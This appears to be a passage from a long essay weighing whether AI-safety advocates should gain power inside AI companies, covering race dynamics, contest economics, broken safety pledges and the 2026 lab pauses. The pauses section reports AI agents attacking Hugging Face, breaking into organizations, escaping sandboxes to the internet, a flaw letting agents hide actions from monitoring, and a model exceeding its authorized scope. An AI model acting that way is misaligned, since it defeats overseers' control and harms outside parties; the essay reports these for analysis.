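Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in the months before ChatGPT appeared is the best evidence that a company can get near the frontier without speeding everyone up. Ngo, who criticizes much of what Anthropic has done, calls the decision laudable. Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic held Claude back because it feared accelerating the race. A commenter on Ngo's post wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake.

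The same commenter thought that if Anthropic had gone first, his grandmother would now be using Claude instead of ChatGPT, and politicians would pay more attention to Amodei. Another commenter wished Anthropic had gone first. If the strategy is to accumulate power, this is a serious criticism, because Anthropic gave up a chance to become the best-known AI company and the boom began anyway.

The decision limited two of the three effects, because a chatbot that nobody outside the company could use attracted few new investors and didn't show rivals how popular such a product could be. Anthropic still published research on how to train one. Holding Claude back delayed the boom by months at most, and Anthropic released it in March 2023, when further delay could no longer prevent much. This suggests that a company can avoid starting a commercial race but will find it hard to stay out of one that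 others start.

### How large the added risk is

Some of Ngo's readers thought he couldn't condemn the strategy without saying how much harm it had done. The people he criticized had mostly accepted that speeding up AI was bad in itself but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. One commenter praised him for starting an account of the harm but asked for someone to do it "using numbers instead of just vibes".

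Ngo replied that he couldn't make such estimates reliably, and doubted that the people he criticized could either. He said he wasn't even confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world. He mainly wanted to show that people who say they will reduce a danger shouldn't be trusted with power if they tend to increase it. This may be a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't give us an estimate of *a*.

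One of Ngo's readers thought that safety-minded people had brought forward AI progress by two to four years at most, because other companies were already scaling up their models. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. That guess, made soon after the launch, looks low now if ChatGPT caused even a small part of the investment that followed. Both figures are individual opinions, and neither is an estimate of how much the risk of catastrophe rose.

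Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose plan was expected to remove three percentage points of risk, also brings dangerous AI forward by six months. The plan breaks even if each lost year adds six points of risk, because losing half a year then adds three. The plan reduces risk overall only if a lost year adds less than that.

People who want to slow down now, including Amodei, tend to think that delaying powerful AI by a year would be very valuable. If they are right, any company that sped up its arrival by such a year did serious harm. Amodei's defense would be that the time Anthropic and OpenAI used up was less valuable because models were still too weak to be worth studying.

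That defense works if the early push moved the whole schedule forward once. The world would then lose a year with weak models, when governments could have prepared and theorists could have worked, but it would still have as long as before with the strong models that Amodei thinks are worth studying. If the push also brought in money and talent that keep AI progressing faster, it will shorten that later period too. ChatGPT's effect on investment suggests that at least some of the speedup is lasting.

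The added risk also depends on when a group starts. When OpenAI entered in 2015, DeepMind had few serious rivals, and OpenAI's success changed what many others tried to build. A careful company that entered today would probably add less risk, because many rivals are already racing. But with so many rivals, it would be much less likely to become a leader, so *q* would be lower too.

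## The objection that too little is left for the goal

A company could reach the frontier without speeding anyone up and still have little left for safety, because safety work needs much the same resources as staying ahead. While a cluster of chips is training the next model, nobody can use it to search the current one for hidden aims. The researchers best able to find out why a model deceives people could also make it more capable. Political goodwill is limited too, and a company that has just asked ministers for power stations and protection from foreign rivals has less of it left when it asks for strict rules.

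If the company moves its chips, staff and time to safety while its rivals carry on, it falls behind and loses the position that was supposed to make its caution matter, but keeping up leaves it with few resources for safety. The break-even condition accounts for this with m, the chance that a group with the position has enough means left. Separately, w covers whether its leaders would still want to use those means for safety.

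### Tullock's contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modeled a contest in which rivals spend money to win a prize, as companies do when they lobby for the same monopoly. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets their money back. So a company that spends $3 million of the $10 million total has a 30% chance.

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and the others spend Y between them, its expected profit is

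**V × x / (x + Y) − x**

It gains by spending more until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. Equal rivals all end up spending the same, so Y is (n − 1)x, and each rival spends (n − 1)V / n². Together they spend

**(n − 1)V / n**

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, derives the same result from a more general model.

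With two rivals and a prize of $100 million, each spends $25 million, so together they use up half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of $25 million. If they agreed to spend only $5 million each, each would expect to gain $45 million. But either could break the agreement by spending $17 million, which would give it a 77% chance of winning and an expected gain of about $60 million. With five rivals, each spends $16 million and expects to gain only $4 million, and together they use up 80% of the prize.

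The winner of the five-way contest still spends only $16 million to get $100 million. The other four bear most of the loss, which matters for AI safety if some of them also meant to use the prize well. But AI companies compete again with every generation of models, so the winner needs much of its prize for the next round, especially if investors will still fund the losers.

A company that sets money aside for safety competes at a disadvantage, and Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals give an estimate of how much it loses. Suppose the company puts 20% of its spending into safety work that doesn't help it win. Every dollar's worth of competing then costs it $1.25. If c is that cost and each of its n − 1 rivals has a cost of 1, its chance of winning is 1 − c(n − 1) / (c + n − 1).

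| Companies in the contest | Share of the prize they use up if all are equal | Each company's chance if all are equal | Careful company's chance if it puts 20% into safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |

Among five companies, the careful one competes much less because it gets so little for each dollar, and if it put 25% into safety it would do best to drop out. The calculation treats safety work as a pure loss, which is harsh. A company with better researchers could still compete despite the handicap, and some safety work recovers its cost, as human feedback did by making chatbots easier to use. But a small handicap could plausibly do a lot of harm to a company that has many similar competitors.

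### Where AI differs from the model

AI companies bid for the same chips and researchers and repeat much of one another's work, but their spending also creates things of value. A data center keeps running after a rival releases a better model, and a company in third place can still have millions of customers. Corchón points out that a competitor's chance of winning can also be interpreted as its share of the prize, which suits a market with several sellers.

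Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, studied contests in which the prize grows with total spending. Chung proved that under Tullock's rule rivals still spend too much, even though each has a reason to hold back because part of the benefit goes to others. They spend too little only if extra spending does very little to improve the spender's own chances of winning.

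In Chung's example, the prize is twice the square root of total spending, and the gain is the prize minus that spending. Total spending of 1 is best, creating a prize of 2 and a gain of 1. Two rivals together spend 2.25 to create a prize of 3, so the gain falls to 0.75. Five rivals spend 3.24 to create a prize of 3.6, so the gain falls to 0.36. They waste 64% of the best possible gain, which is still a lot, though less than the 80% of the prize that five rivals spend in Tullock's contest. Chung's calculation leaves out harm to people outside the contest, including any danger from faster AI progress.

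Rivals also have less reason to spend if who wins depends more on luck and less on spending. In one version of the model that Corchón describes, halving the effect of spending also halves the share of the prize that rivals use up, so five rivals would use up 40% instead of 80%.

A larger prize can make the problem worse. In Tullock's model, a fixed number of rivals use up the same share of the prize whatever its size. But Corchón lets new rivals join until competing earns them no more than ordinary business would. If ordinary business would earn each rival $4 million, a $100 million prize attracts five rivals and a $400 million prize attracts ten, who use up a larger share, 90%. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes a different contest, with many winners, in which each extra unit of effort costs a rival more than the last. There the share rises with the prize even if the number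 of rivals stays fixed, and the rivals can spend more than all the prizes are worth.

### Spending a lead

Investors can give a company more money, but not the time it has lost. Suppose a company is seven weeks ahead of its rivals and stops for 26 weeks to work on safety. If the rivals continue at the same speed, they catch up after seven weeks and are 19 weeks ahead when the company starts again.

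Slowing down instead of stopping makes the lead last longer but doesn't make it larger. At 80% of its normal speed, the company loses one week of progress in every five, so it uses up its seven-week lead in 35 weeks.

If rivals double their research pace, they will take three and a half weeks instead of seven to catch a company that has stopped. The lead would therefore give the company less time just when AI systems were doing more of the research and people had more to check.

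But if the rivals also stop for 20 of the 26 weeks, the company loses only six weeks and finishes one week ahead. That was a good reason for Amodei, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", to ask the whole industry to slow down instead of just promising to slow down himself.

A better measure of a company's lead than its time at the top of a ranking is how long the second company would take to match what the leader can do now. Time at the top can be badly wrong as a measure. Suppose a company releases the best model on 1 June and a rival passes it on 20 July. The company was at the top for seven weeks, but if the rival's model was nearly finished on 1 June, the company was only days ahead.

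By that measure, leads look short, as Amodei's estimate of a few months suggests. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-week lead equals about two points. At that rate, the one-point gap between Meta's open model and Anthropic's in July 2024 amounted to less than a month of progress.

On 7 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in an index from another testing company, Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later Anthropic held the top two places. But OpenAI already had an unreleased successor to Astra, so Anthropic's lead may have been smaller than the public ranking suggested.

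A leading company can therefore probably stop for a few weeks on its own and keep its place, but it almost certainly can't stop for six months.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Computing power should be easier to give up than time, and OpenAI once promised a lot of it to safety research. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to do the remaining research. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

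OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment was smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023 and nothing it bought later. If OpenAI spread this evenly over four years, alignment would get 5% of the 2023 total each year. If the company's computing power also doubled every year, alignment's share of the current total would fall to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

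OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders reviewed computing budgets every quarter and could grant extra chips in between, but they routinely refused the team's requests. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

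Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment, but Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, since it had expected many teams to contribute. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first.

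Competition explains part of this. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But a company that thought only about the race would have promised less, because breaking the promise damaged its reputation. Politics inside OpenAI probably also mattered. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, although another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever lost the goodwill that his safety team depended on when he tried to use the board's power. He never returned to work after Altman came back, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share.

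### Anthropic's pause pledge

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that dropped the pledge and relied more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

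Leads are so short that this condition will seldom allow a pause. It is also hardest to meet in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic can reasonably reply that if it stopped for six months, a less careful company might end up with the most capable model. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had strong rivals, and the original pledge was meant to bind it when it had a lot to lose by stopping. The change is strong evidence for the objection, because the new condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race instead of on how dangerous its model is.

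### The pauses of 2026

Some critics think AI companies will drop any safety measure that seriously costs them ground. But a few months after Anthropic changed its policy, both it and OpenAI stopped some of their own work:

| What stopped | For how long | What had happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks in August, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September |
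| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning and its external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks in the summer for the reinforcement learning | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and most other use of them with tools | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training had gained limited internet access | Training resumed with internet access blocked |

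The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, escaped from their sandboxes (closed environments for running AI safely) and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so people outside OpenAI benefited too.

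A short stop can evidently help a lot when engineers know what to look for. It is much less likely to show whether a model has unintended aims, because nobody knows how long finding out would take. Even the security problems were hard to find. The Straits Times also reports that earlier in the year METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

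The companies also gave up fairly little by pausing. Eleven days is less than a quarter of a seven-week lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back at around the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Altman and Brockman later complained about what OpenAI had lost by pausing, but the company began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic gave up more when it later delayed pretraining by six weeks, which is most of a seven-week lead, but its other work continued.

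OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic had launched a new model only days before, so OpenAI was giving up a chance to answer it. The reason was the model's behavior, which is what alignment research is about. Still, customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorized, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution.

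The same is true of the pauses, which followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies and exposed them to lawsuits and new rules. These cases refute the claim that companies never give up anything for safety. But none of the companies stopped for months over a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

### A small share of a huge budget

People who defend safety work inside AI companies reply that the share matters less than the amount. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes The Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, as one of the largest efforts to pay for independent alignment research. The fund has a little over £27 million, or about $36 million. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power could match that with less than 0.4% of its spending. If its safety teams got the 1–2% that Superalignment reportedly received,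 they would have $100 million to $200 million worth of computing power a year.

OpenAI adds that some alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also concedes that AI companies have no advantage in many other kinds of research.

Whether a company spends enough on safety depends on how the problem grows. If a fixed set of experiments would solve it, a rich company could easily pay for them. But if every advance in AI creates new dangers to study, safety spending has to keep up with capabilities. Suppose a company's research budget grows from $100 million to $1 billion while the share for safety falls from 10% to 2%. Its safety spending doubles, from $10 million to $20 million, but for every dollar it spends on safety, it now spends $49 on capabilities instead of $9.

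Companies also seem more willing to give up computing power than time. Researchers can run many experiments in parallel, so losing 5% of their chips slows them only a little, whereas a safety review that postpones a release delays everyone. A company could therefore give safety researchers plenty of chips and staff as long as they don't slow it down. Defenders think both sides gain from this arrangement, because the company loses little and the researchers can do work they couldn't do elsewhere.

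Critics answer that safety work which never delays a release may do little except make the company look responsible. They also point out that OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team after promising it enough computing power to affect the schedule for new models.

The objection is right about some kinds of safety work. If a test shows that a model deceives its users, the result is useful only if somebody can hold the model back long enough to fix it. But a better method for reading a model's internal workings is useful whatever the release date, and other companies can use it too. Under the bargain, safety researchers can spend years developing such methods, but they may not have time to apply them to a particular dangerous model.

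### What m depends on

A company needs enough computing power, staff and time together, so m can be low even if the company has plenty of one of them. Suppose it has an 80% chance of having enough computing power and staff for safety and, if it does, a 40% chance of having enough time. Then m is 32%. In the earlier example, where seeking power added two points of risk, the plan breaks even when m is about 33%, so this plan narrowly fails. Unlimited computing power and staff would raise m only to 40%, while doubling the chance of having enough time would raise it to 64%.

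The time a company needs depends on the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can hold back some work for days or weeks, so m may be fairly high for problems that engineers can fix that quickly. If making a model safe takes six months, a company with a seven-week lead would fall behind before it finished unless its rivals stopped too. In that case m depends mostly on what the rivals do, and a company could raise it more by getting them to agree to a joint pause than by adding a few weeks to its lead.

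## The objection that power changes the aims of those who hold it

A company can have the chips, staff and time that safety needs, and its leaders may still spend them on something else. In the break-even condition, w is the chance that they don't. Critics who think w is low have several processes in mind:

- **Selection.** People who object leave or lose their jobs, so a group's aims can change even if nobody's opinions do.
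- **Incentives.** Salary, status and access reward some opinions more than others.
- **Motivated reasoning.** People find good arguments for whatever already pays them.
- **Organizational drift.** Keeping the organization going gradually replaces the purpose it was founded for.

### Who leaves and who stays

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, half of them strict about promises and half flexible. The company breaks three promises, and each time 40% of the remaining strict staff leave but only 10% of the flexible ones do. It ends up with about 11 strict people and 36 flexible ones. The strict group has shrunk from half the staff to less than a quarter, although nobody has changed their mind.

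OpenAI's history somewhat fits this pattern. Anthropic's founders left around the end of 2020, and the two leaders of the Superalignment team left in 2024. But people in the AI industry change jobs often, and one defender of safety work at AI companies says OpenAI's turnover has been above average for all kinds of staff. Showing selection would require comparing how fast safety staff and other staff left, and there seem to be no public figures for that.

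It is just as hard to interpret an absence of resignations. Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move from following the frontier to pushing it. He suspects that they got used to the change gradually, but they may also have agreed with it.

### Incentives, and restraint that earns no credit

Ngo says frankly that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. When Altman argued that rushing toward AGI would help safety, Ngo avoided the thought that Altman might not mean it. He calls this sycophancy, and places it between sincerity and scheming. A sycophant in this sense doesn't lie, but avoids thoughts that would put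 him in conflict with powerful people.

The Prague researcher Jan Kulveit and his group got almost no credit for keeping their ideas for improving language models to themselves. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Kulveit wrote that if they had pursued those ideas, the group might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Selection therefore also works across a whole field, because people who hold back lose influence to people who don't, who then end up advising donors and training newcomers.

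Giving credit for restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have held back. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of an idea and revealing the idea once somebody else has used it. Another had considered this, but thought that proving an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments. A third preferred to mark people down for the harm they do, because harm at least leaves some evidence.

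Ngo replied that communities that reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. That is plausible for research, where a few people can have an important idea. It is less plausible for decisions inside companies that spend billions, where a small group with a good reputation has no vote. Kulveit thinks the incentives have to change, since most people can't keep sacrificing money and status for years. His group's funding has improved since the start of 2026, though he doesn't think this affects his argument.

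### Experiments on power

Psychologists have studied whether power itself changes people, but many of their best-known results are weak. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organizers had coached the guards to be harsh.

David Kipnis ran a better-controlled study, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. He asked 28 students to each manage four workers in another building. The workers didn't exist, and every manager saw the same output. Half of the managers could raise pay, cut it or fire people, while the others could only persuade. The managers with these powers tried to influence the workers more often, rated their work lower, and gave themselves more of the credit for it. The design is good, but the sample is very small.

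Later researchers often asked people to write about a time when they had power. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 57 people wrote about either this or a time when someone had power over them, then drew a letter E on their foreheads. A third of the first group drew an E that was readable only from their own point of view, compared with 12% of the second. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's perspective. When the Many Labs 3 project repeated an experiment from the same paper with more than 3,000 people, it found essentially no effect.

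Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used real money, which makes their study more relevant. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers or more options. In the second experiment, with 240 participants, the researchers measured honesty beforehand. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse as the game went on.

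However, a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. The laboratory part of the study used the same kind of writing task as Galinsky's, so the money experiments deserve more weight. But those experiments lasted only about an hour, whereas founders hold power for years and have colleagues who argue with them.

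### Reasoning toward what pays

The evidence on motivated reasoning is stronger. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and had them bargain for money as the plaintiff and the defendant. When people learned their roles before they read the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, only 6% failed. People who already knew their side interpreted the same facts in its favor.

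Someone who joins an AI company and then studies whether AI companies are good for the world is in the position of the first group. This gives people good reason to write down, before they take a job, what would make them leave it. Kulveit doubts that cleverness helps, because in clever people "the justification engine just produces smarter justifications". He says that people's beliefs shift until the well-paid choice looks harmless or even helpful, and that people rarely decide to do harm for money.

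Arguments about consequences make self-serving reasoning easy, because there are so many possible futures to choose from. To show how such reasoning can go in a circle, Ngo imagines people at Anthropic considering whether to support a pause. They believe the company is unusually altruistic, so they think the world is better off when it is strong. Anything that weakens it is therefore bad for the world, and it shouldn't give up much to support a pause. The benefit to the world is postponed, and next year they can repeat the argument. Every step depends on their good opinion of the company. Ngo says he would feel significantly better about Anthropic if it could point to scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

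He imagined this argument and did not claim to have heard it. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining in the autumn counts against him to some extent, because the company did lose ground as a result. Anthropic's February condition for pausing, that it must have a significant lead, fits his circle much better.

### When the organization becomes the purpose

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties, which wanted to give power to ordinary people, were run by small groups of officials. He studied mainly the German Social Democrats, whose party he had belonged to. He argued that a party needs full-time leaders to win, and that these leaders learn skills the members lack and control the party's newspapers and money. They also come to depend on the party for their income and standing, so they avoid anything that might get it banned or broken up.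 Michels called this tendency toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy". In 1914 the Social Democrats, who had campaigned against war, voted to fund the German war effort.

Other scholars found organizations that outlived their goals. In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the American foundation that had paid for research on polio. After a vaccine arrived in 1955, the foundation stayed open, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. In 1955, Sheldon Messinger described the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for old-age pensions. As Social Security made its plan less relevant, its leaders kept the movement going partly by selling vitamins.

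The polio case shows that drift can be harmless or even useful, and the iron law of oligarchy also has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and colleagues examined an American printers' union in which two parties regularly voted each other out of office. One of their explanations was that union officials earned little more than printers, so they could bear to lose an election and return to the trade. Leaders of AI companies have much more to lose. A founder who stops a model may lose a fortune in shares and his standing among the few people who shape the technology.

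### Pessimization

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean bringing about the opposite of your stated goal. It can happen because enemies set out to harm your interests, because your own work helps other people who want something else, or because people who claim to share your goal are working against it. He thinks early warnings about AGI are an example of the second cause. The people giving the warnings had few practical suggestions for reducing the danger, so much of the attention the warnings attracted went into founding AI companies.

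Ngo distrusts giving great power to people who set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and did the reverse, and to communities that fail to hold them accountable. He thinks more power would only amplify whatever went wrong. If people did the opposite of what they intended, their next plan for the world is hard to trust, even if speeding up AI turns out to have been good.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that activists take on hard problems against strong opponents, so some of them will lose, make mistakes or attract opportunists. It argues that Ngo compares them with an imaginary group that never goes wrong, when it would be fairer to compare them with whoever would have taken their place. In AI, that might have been a community of optimists who hardly noticed the risk, and the essay concludes that safety advocates did much better than that.

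Ngo granted that the concept could demoralize people, and that they might just use it to attack one another. He also said that failing to describe the mechanisms more precisely should count significantly against the concept.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the mistakes mostly increased people's power. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes leave people with too little power and sometimes with too much. In the history of chatbots, most of the choices Ngo criticizes brought money, staff or influence to the people who made them. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the clearest exception. That pattern supports Ngo, but the choices came from a small circle of people who influenced one another, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices would be.

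### Ruthenis's test

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, proposed a harsher model of AI companies in early 2026. He thinks that a company's safety teams, policies and good intentions are real and affect what it does, but that the company will bend or drop any of them every time they seriously conflict with its power or its ability to advance capabilities. Nobody has to plan this. Staff and even leaders can be completely sincere, because they come to explain what they are doing in ways that fit whatever the company does, and those who can't adjust leave.

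The model fits the broken computing promise to the Superalignment team and Anthropic's dropped pause pledge. Ruthenis also said what would count against it, which was an act for the sake of safety that cost a company a lot and did not predictably improve its products, image or fundraising. The only case that came to his mind was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was then unresolved. He expected Anthropic to give in, either openly or gradually, or else to be destroyed. He said that he would think meaningfully better of the company in either of two cases:

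- The partnership continued on Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon did not wear them down later.
- The partnership ended at great cost to Anthropic, but it survived and remained a frontier company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Neither side gave way, and on 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. This let him bar the company from military contracts and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

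Anthropic sued over both orders. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for speaking out about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority decided that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

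The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence they relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the order was still in force.

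The outcome comes close to the second of Ruthenis's conditions. Anthropic lost the partnership and kept its terms, and it was still among the leading developers when it sold shares to the public in November. It is less clear whether the sacrifice was great. In March nobody knew how far the government would go, so Anthropic was risking much more than one contract, but investors still wanted the shares. The stand probably also improved Anthropic's reputation with some customers and recruits, so it doesn't fully meet Ruthenis's requirement that the act bring no such benefit.

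A more cynical commenter thought Anthropic was really defending its own control over its models. That may be true, but if giving in and refusing both count as seeking power, no outcome could disprove the theory.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause only a week before Hegseth's order, so within a few days it abandoned one commitment and accepted heavy losses to keep another. It lost money and political favor by refusing the Pentagon, but it would have lost its place in the race by pausing. Ruthenis was therefore wrong that companies keep safety commitments only when doing so requires little sacrifice. A narrower version of his model fits better, in which a company may give up a customer for its principles but will rarely give up its place in the race.

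National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the power it used against Anthropic on other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

### Replies to the objection

Some people can disagree with their employer and stay. The defender of safety work quoted earlier says he doesn't look for clever ways to justify everything his side does, and thinks people who can't resist social pressure shouldn't work at an AI company. Ngo himself names Leo Gao of OpenAI as someone who now criticizes his employer in public. But people decide for themselves whether they are suited to these jobs, and someone who is easily swayed may not know it until he has been there for years.

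A second reply concerns Ngo's proposed remedy, which is for people to rely more on virtues such as integrity and less on arguments about consequences. One of his readers objected that people can rationalize with virtues too, by choosing whichever rule or virtue suits them. Two people can both value honesty, for example, while one thinks it only forbids lying and the other thinks it requires volunteering every important fact. Another reader answered that a community's rules are at least hard to change quietly. Once everyone knows them, a member who wants to change them has to do so openly, but someone who reasons about consequences can always say that the evidence has changed. That seems right, and it is a reason to write rules down early and in public. But writing them down doesn't guarantee that they will last, as Anthropic's change to its own written policy showed.

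The most important reply is that if everyone who worries about being corrupted refuses power, only people without that worry will hold power. A careful director whose aims have a 50% chance of lasting is still better than one who never had those aims. This reply is convincing when somebody will hold the position anyway, as with an empty board seat. It is weaker for founders, who create a new position and then have to keep it. Ngo accepts that people who care about alignment may gain significant power, provided they are honest about it and have integrity to match.

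### What outsiders could look for

Outsiders can learn little from a leader's stated motives, as Ngo noted in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. They can learn more from an action that a sincere leader would be much more likely to take than a captured one, who now serves the company's success instead of safety. The figures below are invented and start from even odds that a leader is sincere.

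| Action | Chance a sincere leader does it | Chance a captured leader does it | Chance of sincerity if it happens | Chance of sincerity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes safety research | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Refuses a big customer on principle | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Stops alone for six months | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

Publishing research is almost no evidence that a leader is sincere, because nearly all leaders do it. Stopping AI development while others continue would be strong evidence, but not stopping proves little, since even most sincere leaders would think it a mistake to stop alone.

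Donations are also a poor sign of trustworthiness. Ngo points to Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave away large sums and turned out to be a fraud. He gives more weight to people who stand up to the powerful when few others do, and who say in advance what would change their minds and then admit when it has happened. Outsiders can also check whether employees who publicly criticize a company keep their jobs, and whether its leaders support laws that would punish the company for breaking its own promises.

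### What this means for w

This evidence shows that w depends on how long a group must hold power before using it, though it doesn't give a value for w. If the group's aims have a 10% chance of slipping in any year, they have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. In the earlier example, where the attempt added two percentage points of risk, the plan needs w to be at least 53%. With a 10% yearly chance of slipping, w falls below that level after about six years. With a 5% chance, it does so after about twelve years, which is close to OpenAI's current age of eleven.

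It also depends on how much the company would lose by making the final decision. The Pentagon dispute suggests that w may be fairly high when the decision is to turn down a customer. But founders who gain power for safety promise to hold back a dangerous model even if a rival then overtakes them. Anthropic weakened its promise to do that before it was tested, so a figure like the 80% in the earlier example looks too high for that decision.

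## Strategies that depend less on gaining power

Gaining power can have poor odds and still be the best plan available, so the objections to it matter only if another plan would do better. People have proposed informing the public and strengthening institutions, campaigning for a halt to AI development, refusing certain work, and doing research outside the AI companies. Each of these needs some power, if only enough money to pay a researcher, but relies less on the same people still having that power years later.

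### Legitimacy and competence

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo advised people worried about AI to focus more on legitimacy. By this he meant informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated, even after AGI arrives. He also advised them to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful situations.

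Suppose a minister is choosing the head of a new AI agency. One candidate has worried about superintelligence for years but handles crises badly. The other doubts the danger but changes her mind quickly when the evidence changes. Ngo's advice favors the skeptic, because he expected the risks to look less speculative as AI improved. She should then start to take them seriously, while the other candidate would still handle crises badly.

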